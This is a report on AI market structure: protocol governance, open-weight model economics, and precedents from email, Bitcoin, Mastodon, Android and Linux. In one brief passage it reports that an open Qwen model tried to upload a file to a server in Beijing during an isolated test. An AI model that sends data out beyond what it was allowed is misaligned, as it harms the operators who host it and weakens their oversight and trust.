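Without a shared protocol, each assistant needs a separate connection to each program it uses, so connecting five assistants to 200 programs takes 1,000 connections. With a shared protocol, each assistant and each program needs only one, for a total of 205. The Model Context Protocol covers tools and data sources, but not a customer's history with an assistant. Küsters and Kullas suggest that regulators could require dominant platforms to let users export their complete conversations in a form that other software can read.

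Permissions may become a bigger problem as agents do more. An agent that books a business trip needs access to a calendar, a payment card and an airline's website. The owner of a popular platform can give this access to its own agent and refuse it to others. In October 2025, Meta barred competing AI providers from using WhatsApp's business tools but kept its own assistant on the service. The European Commission opened an investigation that December. National AI programmes and export controls could also divide the market by country.

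One system may later come to dominate a fragmented market. If software makers can afford to support only two assistants, they will choose the two most popular, which will make the others less useful.

### Competition above concentrated layers

*Artificial Intelligence markets*, a June 2026 brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports that the number of developers with a model offering the best quality for its price rose from two to eight in three years. A place in this group usually lasts only a few months. Prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. These figures are good evidence that companies compete hard on price and quality, but they do not measure how many customers each company has, and the OECD says that data on market shares are difficult to obtain.

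The chip and cloud markets that AI systems depend on are much more concentrated. The OECD cites estimates for 2023 that Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips that train and run most AI models, and that three companies had 74% of the cloud market. Küsters and Kullas put the cloud shares lower in mid-2025, at 30% for Amazon, 20% for Microsoft and 13% for Google. Nvidia's share alone gives the graphics processor market an HHI of at least 8,100, while the three mid-2025 cloud shares give the cloud market an HHI of at least 900 + 400 + 169 = 1,469.

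Both assessments also find growing vertical integration, where one company owns several layers. For example, Microsoft has put Copilot into its office software. The OECD is also concerned about selective access to the best models. It says Anthropic's decision to release its Mythos models only to selected companies, for cybersecurity reasons, could give those companies an undue advantage.

Nvidia probably benefits from having many developers as customers, because a single buyer could bargain harder. The large cloud companies have mixed incentives, since they earn money from developers whose models compete with their own. Küsters and Kullas warn that competition among models may be fragile, because the next generation could need data centres and power supplies that few companies can afford.

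### How long earlier leaders lasted

Three years of frequent changes at the top is a short record. Some earlier technology leaders lost their position within a few years, while others kept it for decades. The table's figures for BlackBerry come from the research firm comScore. The other figures from 2009 onwards come from StatCounter, which counts visits to websites, and the 2003 figure for Internet Explorer comes from similar counts of web traffic.

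| Leader | Market | Early share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer | Web browsers, worldwide | About 95% in 2003 | 32% in May 2012, when Chrome overtook it |
| BlackBerry | Smartphones, United States | 43% in January 2010 | 3% in January 2014 |
| Windows | Desktop and laptop computers, worldwide | About 95% in 2009 | About 70% in 2025 |
| Google | Web search, worldwide | About 90% in 2009 | About 90% in 2025 |

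Windows lasted because other companies' software depended on it. In 1999, the judge in the US government's case against Microsoft found that Windows supported over 70,000 programs. A rival system would have needed thousands of programs before most people would consider it, and few companies would have written them for a system without users.

Most websites, by contrast, worked in any browser, so users could leave Internet Explorer by downloading another browser for free. Microsoft also released no major new version between 2001 and 2006. South Korea's experience supports this explanation. Its online banks relied on ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that worked properly only in Internet Explorer, and the browser kept most of the Korean market for years after Chrome had overtaken it worldwide.

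Switching costs explain Google's dominance less well, because anyone can use another search engine at once. But Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 alone to be the default on phones and browsers, according to the 2024 court ruling that it had maintained an illegal monopoly. It also had more user data than its rivals. Internet Explorer came with every Windows computer and still lost to other browsers, so being the default was not enough by itself. Google also kept its search engine good enough that few people had a reason to change the setting.

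BlackBerry had some lock-in. Companies ran its email servers, and its popular messaging service worked only on its own phones until 2013. It still lost to the iPhone and Android phones, partly because they offered touchscreens and far more apps, and partly because people replaced their phones every couple of years anyway. Windows also failed on phones, but it survived because people kept using PCs.

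Four famous cases cannot establish a general rule, but they suggest that an AI model is easy to displace if customers can send the same request to another model. An assistant that holds a firm's records and has permission to act in its other software is more like Windows. Even leaders that were eventually displaced could last a long time. Internet Explorer overtook Netscape in the late 1990s and led for about 13 years, longer than the time left until the end of 2036.

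### Rivalry paid for by investors

Today's competition might also end because it depends partly on investors' money. Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* argues that developers put adoption and growth ahead of short-term profit when they set prices. Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. Küsters and Kullas report that Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and xAI, which buy its chips, and that much of Microsoft's early investment in OpenAI came as credit for its own cloud services. If investors became less willing to provide money, some developers would have to merge, sell themselves or close.

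Defenders of these deals reply that the money buys data centres and other lasting equipment, and that the largest technology companies can pay for it from their own profits. But those profits would have to grow quickly to keep up with the spending. According to the OECD, capital spending by the five largest American technology companies was $400 billion in 2025 and was forecast to reach $660 billion in 2026.

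A loss of funding could still leave several companies in the market. When a developer closes, the others gain its customers and have more money for training. Competition law also makes it harder for the leaders to merge. If four companies each have a quarter of the market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures market concentration, is 2,500, and a merger of two of them raises it to 3,750. Under guidelines from 2023, American authorities presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points to a level above 1,800. But a company can achieve much of the effect of a merger by hiring a rival's staff and licensing its technology, as Microsoft did with Inflection.

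Developers without another large business are the most exposed to a long downturn. Google could probably keep developing Gemini through one with money from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic would have to rely on their AI revenue. The market now includes independent developers as well as technology giants, but it could therefore shrink to three or four companies that also own the data centres.

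## The view that open networks can spread and stay open

Some people expect open systems to spread even if only three or four companies can afford to build the most capable models. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any host can run the model, and the developer cannot take them back. Shared protocols make it easier to combine the model with other companies' products, and people who pool their computers may be able to train its successors. If this view is right, an open system could pass the test for 2036 despite having closed rivals.

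Linux is the best precedent. Linus Torvalds published the first version of this operating system in 1991, and it now runs most web servers, all of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers and, through Android, most smartphones. Torvalds still decides what goes into the main version, but Google and others maintain versions of their own, and nobody could shut them all down. However, thousands of people can improve Linux in small pieces, whereas a much better AI model usually takes one large and expensive training run.

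### How published weights limit their publisher

Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights, and ten hosts download them. Each host can then run the model without any contact with the developer. If the developer doubles its price, customers can get the same model from a host. If it releases a new version that customers dislike, the hosts can keep offering the old one.

Deleting the original file does not take a released model out of circulation either. In August 2024, the company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, and other users put copies back on the site. Some licences also prevent a developer from legally recalling a model. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many open-weight models use, grants an irrevocable right to copy, modify and sell the work.

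Hosts can also fork a model, which means developing their own version of it separately. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions that the original avoided because of Chinese censorship, and published the result under a new name.

The right to fork can restrain a publisher before anybody uses it, because the publisher knows that customers could switch to a fork. In March 2024, the company behind the database program Redis adopted a more restrictive licence. Within days, developers from Amazon, Google and other companies had begun developing the last open version under the name Valkey, and in 2025 Redis offered an open-source licence again. The threat is weaker for AI models, because a fork falls behind unless somebody pays for a new training run.

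### What the publisher keeps

The publisher decides whether to release the next version, and it can also hold back parts of the current one. In August 2026, Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its largest model at the time, but held back some of its features. According to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the downloadable version handles only text and can take in less of it at once, while Alibaba's own service also accepts images and video. Alibaba did not disclose the training data.

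The licence gives Alibaba power over large hosts too. A company that earns more than $50 million a year from hosting the model, or from selling coding assistants built on it, must seek a separate licence. Meeting $1 billion of yearly demand without Alibaba's consent would therefore take at least 20 hosts. Few customers could run the model themselves, because it has 2.4 trillion parameters. A system that depends on such a licence could fail the test for 2036 as it grows, even though anyone can download the weights.

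Even the Apache licence does not grant the right to trade under the publisher's name, so a fork has to build its own reputation, and cautious customers may prefer the original.

Training also affects what a model does on machines the publisher doesn't control. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that the AI company Cohere said an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test in an isolated environment. A host can block such connections but may not notice subtler behaviour.

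### How protocols let rival systems work together

Under the Model Context Protocol, a program such as a customer database has a small piece of software called a server, which lists the actions the program can take and the information each action needs. An assistant reads the list, its model picks an action, and the assistant sends a request in the protocol's standard format. The server carries out the request and returns the result. None of these steps depends on who made the model, so a firm can replace the model and keep its connections.

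Agent2Agent lets one agent hand work to another. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) explains that each agent publishes an "agent card", which describes what it can do and how to reach it. Another agent reads the card and sends a task, and neither has to reveal how it works inside. For example, a shop's agent might use the Model Context Protocol to check its own stock and Agent2Agent to ask a supplier's agent for a price.

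Competitors already cooperate through both protocols. OpenAI and Anthropic jointly developed an extension to the Model Context Protocol that lets tools show forms and charts inside a conversation, and it works in both ChatGPT and Claude. Huawei's phone assistant uses Agent2Agent to start messages and calls in Tencent's WeChat. But app owners can refuse other companies' agents, and the models that the protocols connect may be closed. A protocol can therefore make it easier to leave a company's service without giving anyone else control over it.

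### Who governs the protocols and who pays

Anthropic wrote the Model Context Protocol for its own teams and published it in November 2024. In December 2025 it donated the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Agentic AI Foundation (2025) reported more than 10,000 published servers for the protocol at the time. Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. Agent2Agent moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026.

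According to Techzine's *Google transfers A2A to the Agentic AI Foundation*, the foundation's Governing Board decides on strategy, budget and membership, and its Technical Committee approves and reviews projects. Eight "Platinum" members each have a seat on both: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The board's chair, David Nalley, works for Amazon. Nalley (2026) notes in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that anyone can watch the committee's meetings.

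Members' dues fund the Agentic AI Foundation. Its price list charges $350,000 for Platinum members, $200,000 for Gold members that already belong to the Linux Foundation, and between $5,000 and $75,000 for Silver members, depending on their size. No Platinum places are left. Eighteen companies joined as Gold members at the start, Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced 18 more in February, and Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) reported four more in May. If all of them have stayed, the 40 Gold members owe $8 million in total and elect a representative to one shared board seat, while the Platinum members owe $2.8 million and have eight seats.

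These seats do not give direct control over the Model Context Protocol. Its rules reserve the posts that decide technical questions for individuals rather than companies, partly to prevent any one organisation from taking over. Two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision and can appoint or remove the Core Maintainers below them. Only the Lead Maintainers can propose changes to these rules, but two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and a Linux Foundation company must approve them. Both Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic. Delimarsky joined Soria Parra in the role in April (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

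Before the protocol moved, Agent2Agent's governance document gave seats to companies instead of individuals, with one vote each for Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. Four members made a quorum, so three companies could win a vote if only four attended, but no company could win one alone. This arrangement spread control more widely than one in which the two most powerful people have the same employer, though company seats may look less neutral than individual ones.

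Anthropic's influence over the Model Context Protocol still has limits. The specification has an Apache licence, and the developers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot decide for themselves whether to adopt a new version. If they refused, existing servers could keep using the old one. These developers could also fork the protocol, but that would be harder than forking a model, because a modified protocol is useful only if the programs at the other end adopt it too, while a host can serve a modified model to its customers alone. Anthropic could therefore probably get its way on details too minor to justify a fork. It could not shut the protocol down or turn it against rival models, so the protocol seems to meet the second condition of the test today.

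### Pooling data and computing power

Some researchers want open networks to build models as well as connect them. *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, by Singh, Lu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, argues that much of the most useful data is out of any one company's reach. Hospitals, for example, cannot simply hand over their patients' records. With federated learning, each hospital can train a copy of a model on its own records and share only the changes to the model. A central coordinator normally combines these changes, but the MIT group wants participants to find suitable partners and work together without one.

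Singh and colleagues base their proposal on the internet, where anyone who follows the standards can start a website. To build something similar for AI, developers would have to protect private data, check and reward contributions, organise the work, and make the result easy to use. They admit that secure computing on data from many owners is still impractical. They also propose well-equipped "super-nodes" to enforce the rules, and these could become new central points. The proposal is most promising where data is scarce and sensitive. A hospital network that analysed a fifth of a country's medical scans would be influential in that market, even if its AI model were poor at everything else.

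In *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (Fair Observer, 2026), Jake Brukhman argues for networks that pool computing power from independently owned computers. He argues that a government can seize a data centre but not millions of scattered laptops, phones and servers. He points to a 72-billion-parameter model that one such network trained in 2026, although he accepts that these networks are still behind the frontier. Brukhman has a financial interest in the argument because he runs CoinFund, which invests in companies that build them.

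Brukhman also expects pooled computing to be cheap because people have already bought the devices. But the owners still pay for electricity, and an ordinary laptop does much less AI work per unit of electricity than a specialised chip. Pooling may be more attractive as protection against a shutdown than as a way to save money.

### Costly to build and cheap to copy

Brukhman himself names the main economic problem with open models, which is that they cost a lot to build and almost nothing to copy. Suppose a developer spends $200 million training a model that will do a billion tasks before it becomes outdated, and each task costs 30 cents to run. The developer must charge 50 cents a task to break even. Another host has no training costs, so it can charge 35 cents and still profit. If the developer matches that price and keeps every customer, it earns $50 million above running costs, a quarter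 of what it spent on training. If it keeps a tenth of them, it earns $5 million.

Meta's open models create the same opportunity for other companies. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) reports that customers can download Muse Spark Open through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Hugging Face. The three cloud companies can charge for the machines that run it, although Meta paid for the training.

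### Alibaba and Meta in 2026

In the spring, this problem seemed to be pushing two of the largest open-weight developers towards closed models. Alibaba released three closed models in three days, which OODA Loop's *Alibaba Unveils Third Closed-Source AI Model in Focus on Profit* took as a sign that the company wanted to make money from its best work. One of the three, Qwen3.5-Omni, had an open predecessor. Alibaba's cloud division explained that the Omni models had relatively few downloads, according to Digital Today. Meta also released Muse Spark as a closed model on April 8, though it hoped to open later versions (Fortune, 2026).

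Alibaba and Meta both changed direction in August. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max, the first of its top "Max" models with downloadable weights. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026), Meta published Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for the United States to lower its barriers to open models so that they could compete with Chinese ones. In October, Meta released Muse Spark Open, a much larger model with 816 billion parameters. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertises that the model can run on Apple desktop computers.

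In November, Alibaba kept its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, closed. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that the company published the smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B under the Apache licence in December. Alibaba has mostly kept its best models closed and published smaller ones, though it did publish Qwen3.8-Max. The reports of a retreat correctly described the spring but wrongly predicted what Meta would do.

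Open networks can survive such reversals if another developer publishes a good enough model in the meantime. Suppose five developers each independently have a 50% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that at least one publishes is 97% in a single year, and the chance that at least one publishes every year for ten years is 73%. If a network relies on one developer with a 90% chance of publishing each year, the ten-year figure is only 35%, so several unreliable publishers are safer than one fairly reliable one.

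Developers' decisions to publish weights are connected, because a new law, a serious accident or a rise in training costs could lead several of them to stop at the same time. DeepSeek has already set safety conditions for releasing its most capable weights, according to a TechNode headline in December.

### Who could pay for open models

A developer could earn more from hosting if it sold a model as a closed service for a while and published the weights later. In the earlier example, if the developer sold half of the billion tasks at 50 cents each before publication, it would recover $100 million, half of its training cost. However, other hosts would always be selling an older model. The developer could also charge hosts a licence fee of 20 cents a task, which would cover the whole training cost if everyone paid. But to enforce the fee, it would have to keep the right to refuse hosts, which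 would weaken the protection that open weights are supposed to give.

Governments can pay for models that bring in no revenue. In September 2025, two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre published the model Apertus with its training data and methods, so others could in principle rebuild it. Its largest version had 70 billion parameters and was well behind the most capable models. A government that paid for a much larger model might want some control over who could use it.

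Hardware makers have a commercial reason to give models away, because every host needs chips. Nvidia already publishes open models called Nemotron. If it makes 50 cents of profit on each dollar of chip sales, a model that costs $1 billion to develop pays for itself by bringing in $2 billion of extra sales. Nvidia would have less reason to fund these models if hosts began to run them on other companies' chips.

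The companies that use open models could also share the cost, as they do for protocols. But the Agentic AI Foundation's Platinum and Gold dues come to about $11 million a year, and Google spent more than ten times that on computing power to train Gemini Ultra in 2023, according to estimates well above $100 million. Frontier models have become more expensive since then.

Brukhman's solution is to pay contributors in tokens, as Bittensor already does. This could bring in many small contributors, but someone has to buy the tokens. If anyone can copy the finished model and run it elsewhere, users have little reason to buy them, and contributors depend on investors who hope the price will rise. The network could instead charge for access and prevent anyone from obtaining the complete weights. Contributors would then earn income from users, but nobody could fork the model.

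## The view that open networks concentrate again as they grow

Anyone can run a mail server, but a recent survey found that Google and Microsoft now receive the mail for about half of the popular internet domains it covered. People who expect open networks to concentrate again think the same will happen with AI, with many hosts and developers at first and then a few that most users depend on. If they are right, an open system could win a fifth of a market by 2036 but lose its decentralisation as it grows.

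### Why openness may not be enough

Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal, described the problem in *My first impressions of web3*, an essay from January 2022. Web3 refers to online services built on blockchains, which supporters hoped would free users from large platforms. Marlinspike objected that people do not want to run their own servers, and that even software companies avoid it. Web3 programs on phones and in browsers therefore get blockchain data from somebody else's server. He found that nearly all of them relied on two companies and did not check the data they received. He had made a digital artwork and recorded his ownership on a blockchain. When the marketplace OpenSea removed the artwork from its site, it also disappeared from his wallet program, which got its list of artworks from OpenSea, even though the blockchain still recorded him as the owner.

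His other objection is that protocols change more slowly than platforms. WhatsApp took about a year to add end-to-end encryption, while most email still lacks it after more than 30 years. One company could make the decision for WhatsApp, but thousands of independent operators and software makers would have to agree on a change to email.

Fortune (2022) reported that Vitalik Buterin accepted this as a description of blockchains at the time but thought it missed where they were going. Better software could let phones check the servers' answers, although the companies could still refuse to answer. The programmer André Staltz, who works on a protocol, agreed that protocols change slowly but considered this a strength, because people can depend on something that stays the same. This argument applies better to a message format than to an AI model, which becomes outdated within months.

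The media scholar Nathan Schneider is more concerned with money and authority than with software. In *Decentralization* (2019), he argued that the word is often used as rhetoric, drawing attention to some parts of a system and away from others. For example, thousands of computers may maintain a blockchain while a few investors own most of its tokens. He wants designers to expect power to concentrate somewhere and to decide in advance how its holders will be accountable. In his later book *Governable Spaces*, he argues that online communities tend to give their administrators almost total power, a pattern he calls "implicit feudalism". If so, splitting a network into a hundred servers may still leave each server's users under the control of its administrator.

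David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker apply a similar argument to AI in *Open (For Business)* (2023). They argue that a few large companies control most of the chips, data and paid labour needed to build AI models, a point they developed in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (*Nature*, 2024). They accept that openness lets people inspect and adapt models, but deny that it spreads control by itself. Openness can even strengthen the company that offers it. Meta created PyTorch, the software that most AI researchers use to build models, so outsiders' work fits Meta's own systems and Meta can use their improvements for free.

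The record since then partly supports them. Alibaba and Meta, two of the largest publishers of open-weight models, are technology giants, but DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund.

### From convenience to control

The first people to join an open network often enjoy running their own machines. Later users mostly want the service, so they choose whichever provider is easiest to use.

Spam and security problems then make it more expensive to run an independent server. *Not that Simple*, by Holzbauer, Ullrich and colleagues, reports that the number of standards documents about email and its security grew from under 100 to nearly 500 over two decades. Suppose keeping a mail server secure and off other operators' blocklists takes five hours a month at $50 an hour, however many mailboxes it has. If a provider charges $6 a month per mailbox, a firm needs at least 42 mailboxes before its own server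 is cheaper. If new standards double the work, it needs at least 84.

Large hosts also have lower costs because they can keep their machines busy. *Exploring Privacy and Security as Drivers for Environmental Sustainability* (2025) warns that email would probably use far more energy if every user ran a server, because each server would have to stay on all the time. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) cites earlier research reporting that independent websites also moved to shared hosts and that a few companies came to dominate web hosting.

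AI hosts have a similar advantage. If a rented machine costs $2 an hour and can do 1,000 tasks in that time, a host that keeps it busy pays 0.2 cents a task. A firm that rents the same machine for 20 tasks an hour pays 10 cents. This saving gives hosts a large advantage over firms that run their own models. But a host only needs enough customers to fill its machines, so the saving gives the biggest host little advantage over the tenth-biggest.

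Defaults can send new users to a provider that is already large. In May 2023, the developers of Mastodon, a social network made up of independent servers, changed their phone app so that new users joined the developers' own server unless they chose another.

Once a few providers serve most users, they can also decide which upgrades succeed. In February 2024, Google began requiring anyone who sent more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail users to authenticate those messages in specified ways. The email standards did not require this, but few businesses could manage without reaching Gmail users.

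### Email hosting

Each internet domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign, has a public record that names the server accepting its mail. In *Who's Got Your Mail?*, Liu, Akiwate and colleagues (2021) combined these records with the servers' security certificates and greeting messages to identify who really ran each server. Their method failed on 21 of the 1,200 domains they checked by hand. They then applied it to nine snapshots of the same 93,538 popular domains, taken over four years.

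| Who handled incoming mail | June 2017 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 26.2% | 28.5% |
| Microsoft | 7.9% | 10.8% |
| Five largest companies together | 40.1% | 49.0% |
| The domain's owner | 11.7% | 7.9% |

These shares give an HHI of just under 1,000 for 2021, which American authorities would consider below moderate concentration. But the shares count every domain equally, whether it has one mailbox or 50,000. The leader also depends on the sample. Among 580,537 randomly chosen .com domains, the web host GoDaddy had 29.0% and Google had 9.4%.

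Li, Lu and colleagues, in *Understanding and Characterizing Intermediate Paths of Email Delivery*, counted messages rather than domains. Their sample was 105 million emails that a Chinese provider's customers received through intermediate servers in 2024. Microsoft handled about 70% of these routes, and the HHI was 4,000. The sample excludes mail sent directly from the sender's server to the recipient's, so it doesn't measure Microsoft's share of all email, but it shows a dependence on Microsoft that a count of domains largely misses.

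*They Will See Johnny's Message* (Park, Nam and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest figures, from tests of mail servers in August and September 2026. Of the 508,116 popular domains tested at the stage where one server passes mail to another, Google handled about 29% and Microsoft between 20% and 22%. The 2021 figures used a different list of domains, so comparing the two does not give an exact growth rate.

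Park and colleagues mainly wanted to know which servers supported new encryption that future quantum computers should be unable to break. A third of the domains in the sample had this support. Google handled about 87% of those, so it had upgraded more than 140,000 domains. None of the Microsoft servers tested supported the encryption, which left more than 100,000 domains without it. Fewer than 850 domains with their own servers supported it.

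Concentrated hosting allowed an old protocol to change quickly, which partly contradicts Marlinspike. But the new encryption works only if both the sender's and the recipient's servers use it. In a separate test, only two of eight providers used it when sending mail, and Google was not one of the two.

### Bitcoin mining pools

Bitcoin miners compete to add the next block of transactions to the ledger. One of them succeeds about every ten minutes and collects a reward. A miner with a hundred-thousandth of the network's computing power would win about once every two years, so small miners join pools, which combine their power and share the rewards. The pool's operator usually decides which transactions go into a block. *Lattice* (2026), a design for another blockchain, explains that banning pools would not work because any two miners can privately agree to split their rewards.

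Large miners also waste less work. When two miners find a block at almost the same moment, the network eventually discards one of the blocks, but a miner does not compete with itself. *The Rich Get Richer in Bitcoin Mining Induced by Blockchain Forks* (2025) shows mathematically that a miner's rate of profit rises with its share of the total computing power. The advantage is small if news of a block travels quickly. If the news takes one second to spread, the chance that another miner finds a competing block in that time is about 0.17% for a miner with 1% of the power and 0.10% for one with 40%. Steady income is probably a stronger reason to join a pool.

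*Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025* reports that Foundry and a group of pools around AntPool controlled 60% to 70% of mining power in the two years to early 2025. Six pools mined 96% to 99% of the blocks. These figures count the AntPool group as one pool because of evidence like that in *Block Template Similarities between Mining Pools* (2024), which compares the proposed blocks that pools send to their miners. Protos' *Troubling new Bitcoin research into Bitmain mining proxies* reports that one supposedly separate pool's proposals were 99% similar to AntPool's and another's were 98% similar. This is good evidence that the two pools pass on AntPool's work, but not that they have the same owner.

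AntPool's group had about 40% of mining power in May 2024, according to mainnet.observer's *AntPool & Friends*. That is less than a majority, but *Lattice* puts the threshold for another kind of attack at one third. In this attack, a pool temporarily hides the blocks it finds so that its rivals waste their work.

In October 2026, Binance announced that it would close its Bitcoin mining pool in November. Brooks (2026), in *Binance Pool Exit Sharpens Bitcoin Mining Concentration Concerns*, reports worries that the pool's miners will move to larger operators. However, mainnet.observer already counted the pool as part of the AntPool group. If that was right, the closure does not remove an independent decision-maker, and any miners who move outside the group will make control less concentrated.

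Independent miners can still take part. They had found 41 blocks in 2026 by November 28, according to EconoTimes' *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026* (2026). Bitcoin produces about one block every ten minutes, so that is less than 0.1% of the total.

The pools cannot change Bitcoin's rules on their own, because users' computers reject blocks that break them. In 2017, companies with more than 80% of mining power supported a plan to double the maximum block size. Its organisers abandoned it that November because too many users and developers objected.

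### Mastodon servers

Each Mastodon server has its own administrator and rules, but users can follow people on other servers. In *Challenges in the Decentralised Web*, Raman, Joglekar and colleagues (2019) analysed 4,328 servers with data collected every five minutes from April 2017 to July 2018. They also collected 67 million public posts and mapped who followed whom.

The top 5% of servers, about 216 of them, had 90.6% of the users. The paper's summary gives a different figure, with 10% of servers hosting almost half of the users, and the two figures cannot both be true of the same group. Either way, the failure of ten servers could have removed 63% of all posts.

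Many servers also rented machines from the same companies, which is the kind of shared point of failure that Buterin warned about. Follower links connected 92% of users in a single group. If five hosting networks had failed, the largest connected group would have contained only 46% of users.

Small servers were often unreliable. During the study, 11% of servers were unavailable at least half of the time, and 21.3% went offline and never came back. This gave cautious newcomers a good reason to choose a big server. Raman, Joglekar and colleagues suggested keeping copies of posts on the servers of people who follow their authors. With copies, losing the three most important hosting networks would remove 11.4% of posts instead of about 70%.

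Their data are now eight years old. Since then, Meta's Threads has begun connecting to the same protocol. Threads had over 400 million monthly users by August 2025, hundreds of times as many as Mastodon, so a single company now has most of the people who could use the protocol. But many Mastodon administrators have blocked Threads, and their servers still work without it.

### Android and Google's app agreements

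Google publishes Android's basic code, and any phone maker can modify it. But most buyers outside China expect Google's app store, whose code Google does not publish. In 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.34 billion over the conditions it attached to the store. Phone makers had to install Google's search app and Chrome browser, and promise not to sell any device that ran a version of Android Google had not approved. An EU court upheld most of the decision in 2022 and reduced the fine slightly.

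To show the effect of preinstalled apps, the Commission compared Android phones, which came with Google's search app, with Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. In 2016, Google received more than 95% of searches on Android phones and less than 25% on Windows phones. People who bought Windows phones may have liked Microsoft's products more than most, but probably not by enough to explain such a large gap.

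After the decision, Google let phone makers in Europe sell unapproved versions alongside approved ones. No unapproved version has since won a large share of European sales, which suggests that the app store mattered more than the ban.

Huawei's experience supports this view. In 2019, American sanctions stopped Google from supplying its apps for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still use Android's published code, but its phone sales outside China collapsed. Later sanctions also cut off its supply of advanced chips, so the missing apps explain only part of the decline.

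Google's control over apps may now extend beyond its own store. In August 2025, it announced that phones it had approved would install only apps from developers registered with Google, even if users got the apps elsewhere. The rule was due to start in four countries in September 2026, though Google later promised experienced users a way around it.

### Why Linux stayed dispersed

Thousands of programmers from competing companies maintain the Linux kernel, the core of the Android operating system. According to the Linux Foundation's 2017 report, Intel's employees had written 13% of recent changes to the kernel, the most of any company, and Red Hat's had written 7%.

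Linux avoids several of the pressures that concentrated email. Anyone can run a copy of Linux without approval from others, whereas an email server has to get past Google's filters to reach Gmail users. The Linux licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to provide the source code, which makes it hard for one company to keep its improvements private. Contributors keep the copyright in their work, so changing the licence would take the consent of thousands of people. The companies that pay for the work compete in other markets, such as chips and cloud services, and they all benefit if none of them controls Linux.

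Users have also replaced a version of open software after its owner withdrew it. In December 2020, Red Hat announced the end of CentOS, a free version of Linux that many companies used on their servers. By the following June, other groups had released two replacements, AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux.

Open-weight models share some of these advantages, because each copy works alone and many competing companies benefit from them. But the Apache licence does not require hosts to publish their improvements, so a company could build a much better private version of an open model, as Google did with Android by adding its own apps.

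### Whether users can still leave

A network can be concentrated because most people prefer the same provider, even though they could easily leave. The test for 2036 depends on whether that provider could withhold the system from most of its users.

| System | How users can leave | What they may lose | Could one company withhold it from most users? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Point their domain to another host | The address, if they do not own the domain | No |
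| Bitcoin mining | Connect their machines to another pool | Little | No |
| Mastodon | Move their account to another server | Old posts | No |
| Android | Install or buy another version | Google's app store and apps that require Google's approval | Largely yes, outside China |
| Linux | Switch to another version or make one | Paid support | No |

All four networks that concentrated have a few large providers, but only Android clearly gives one company this kind of power. Marlinspike himself recognised the value of being able to leave. In Signal's *Reflections*, he wrote that federated services, which consist of connected independent servers, always seem to gather around one provider, but that users know they could leave if it did something bad enough, which works as an implicit threat.

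Many Bitcoin miners left the pool GHash.io in June 2014, when it briefly controlled more than half of the network's computing power, and the operator promised to keep its share below 40%. The danger was obvious because the pool published its share. Miners are less likely to react when several pools use the same operator's blocks without disclosing it, and Protos reports that many miners rarely or never switch pools.

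The ability to leave also does not give users a say while they stay. Schneider would want them to have a vote or a right of appeal as well, since moving is often a nuisance and the next provider may behave the same way.

For AI, the risk depends on what the system does. A firm that uses an open-weight model to summarise its own documents can, like a Linux user, switch hosts without asking anyone. A firm whose agent pays suppliers also needs those suppliers to accept the agent. To keep out fraudulent agents, suppliers might accept only those from a few well-known providers, as some banking apps do not run on phones without Google's approval. The firm could still move its open model to another host, but its suppliers might then reject the agent's orders.

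## Whether businesses that adopt one AI system can leave it

A business that has used an AI system for a month can usually drop it at little cost. After two years, leaving may mean rewriting instructions, moving data and retraining staff. A customer is locked in when leaving would cost more than a better rival is worth. The system's owner can then raise prices or change the rules for that customer, even if good alternatives exist. Lock-in would also make it hard for an open system to win a fifth of a market from established services by 2036. Most businesses can probably still leave today, although some of the best data come from businesses that can leave most easily.

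### From first trial to dependence

A business often starts with a few subscriptions, or with a small program that sends requests to one model. At this stage a programmer can switch the program to another model in minutes, because many developers and hosts accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced. Leaving gets harder as the business builds more around the system.

| What the firm builds up | What it ties the firm to | What leaving involves |
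|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tests | Model | Rewording the prompts and repeating the tests |
| Extra training on the firm's own examples | Model | Repeating the training |
| Searchable company data | Cloud | Copying the data and rebuilding the search and access rules |
| Memory of past work | Application | Exporting the notes or starting again |
| Agents with access to internal tools | Application or agent platform | Rebuilding instructions and permissions |
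| Staff habits | Application | Retraining |
| Security approval | Whichever company receives the data | A new review |
| Bundles | Application | Paying separately for something that came with other software |
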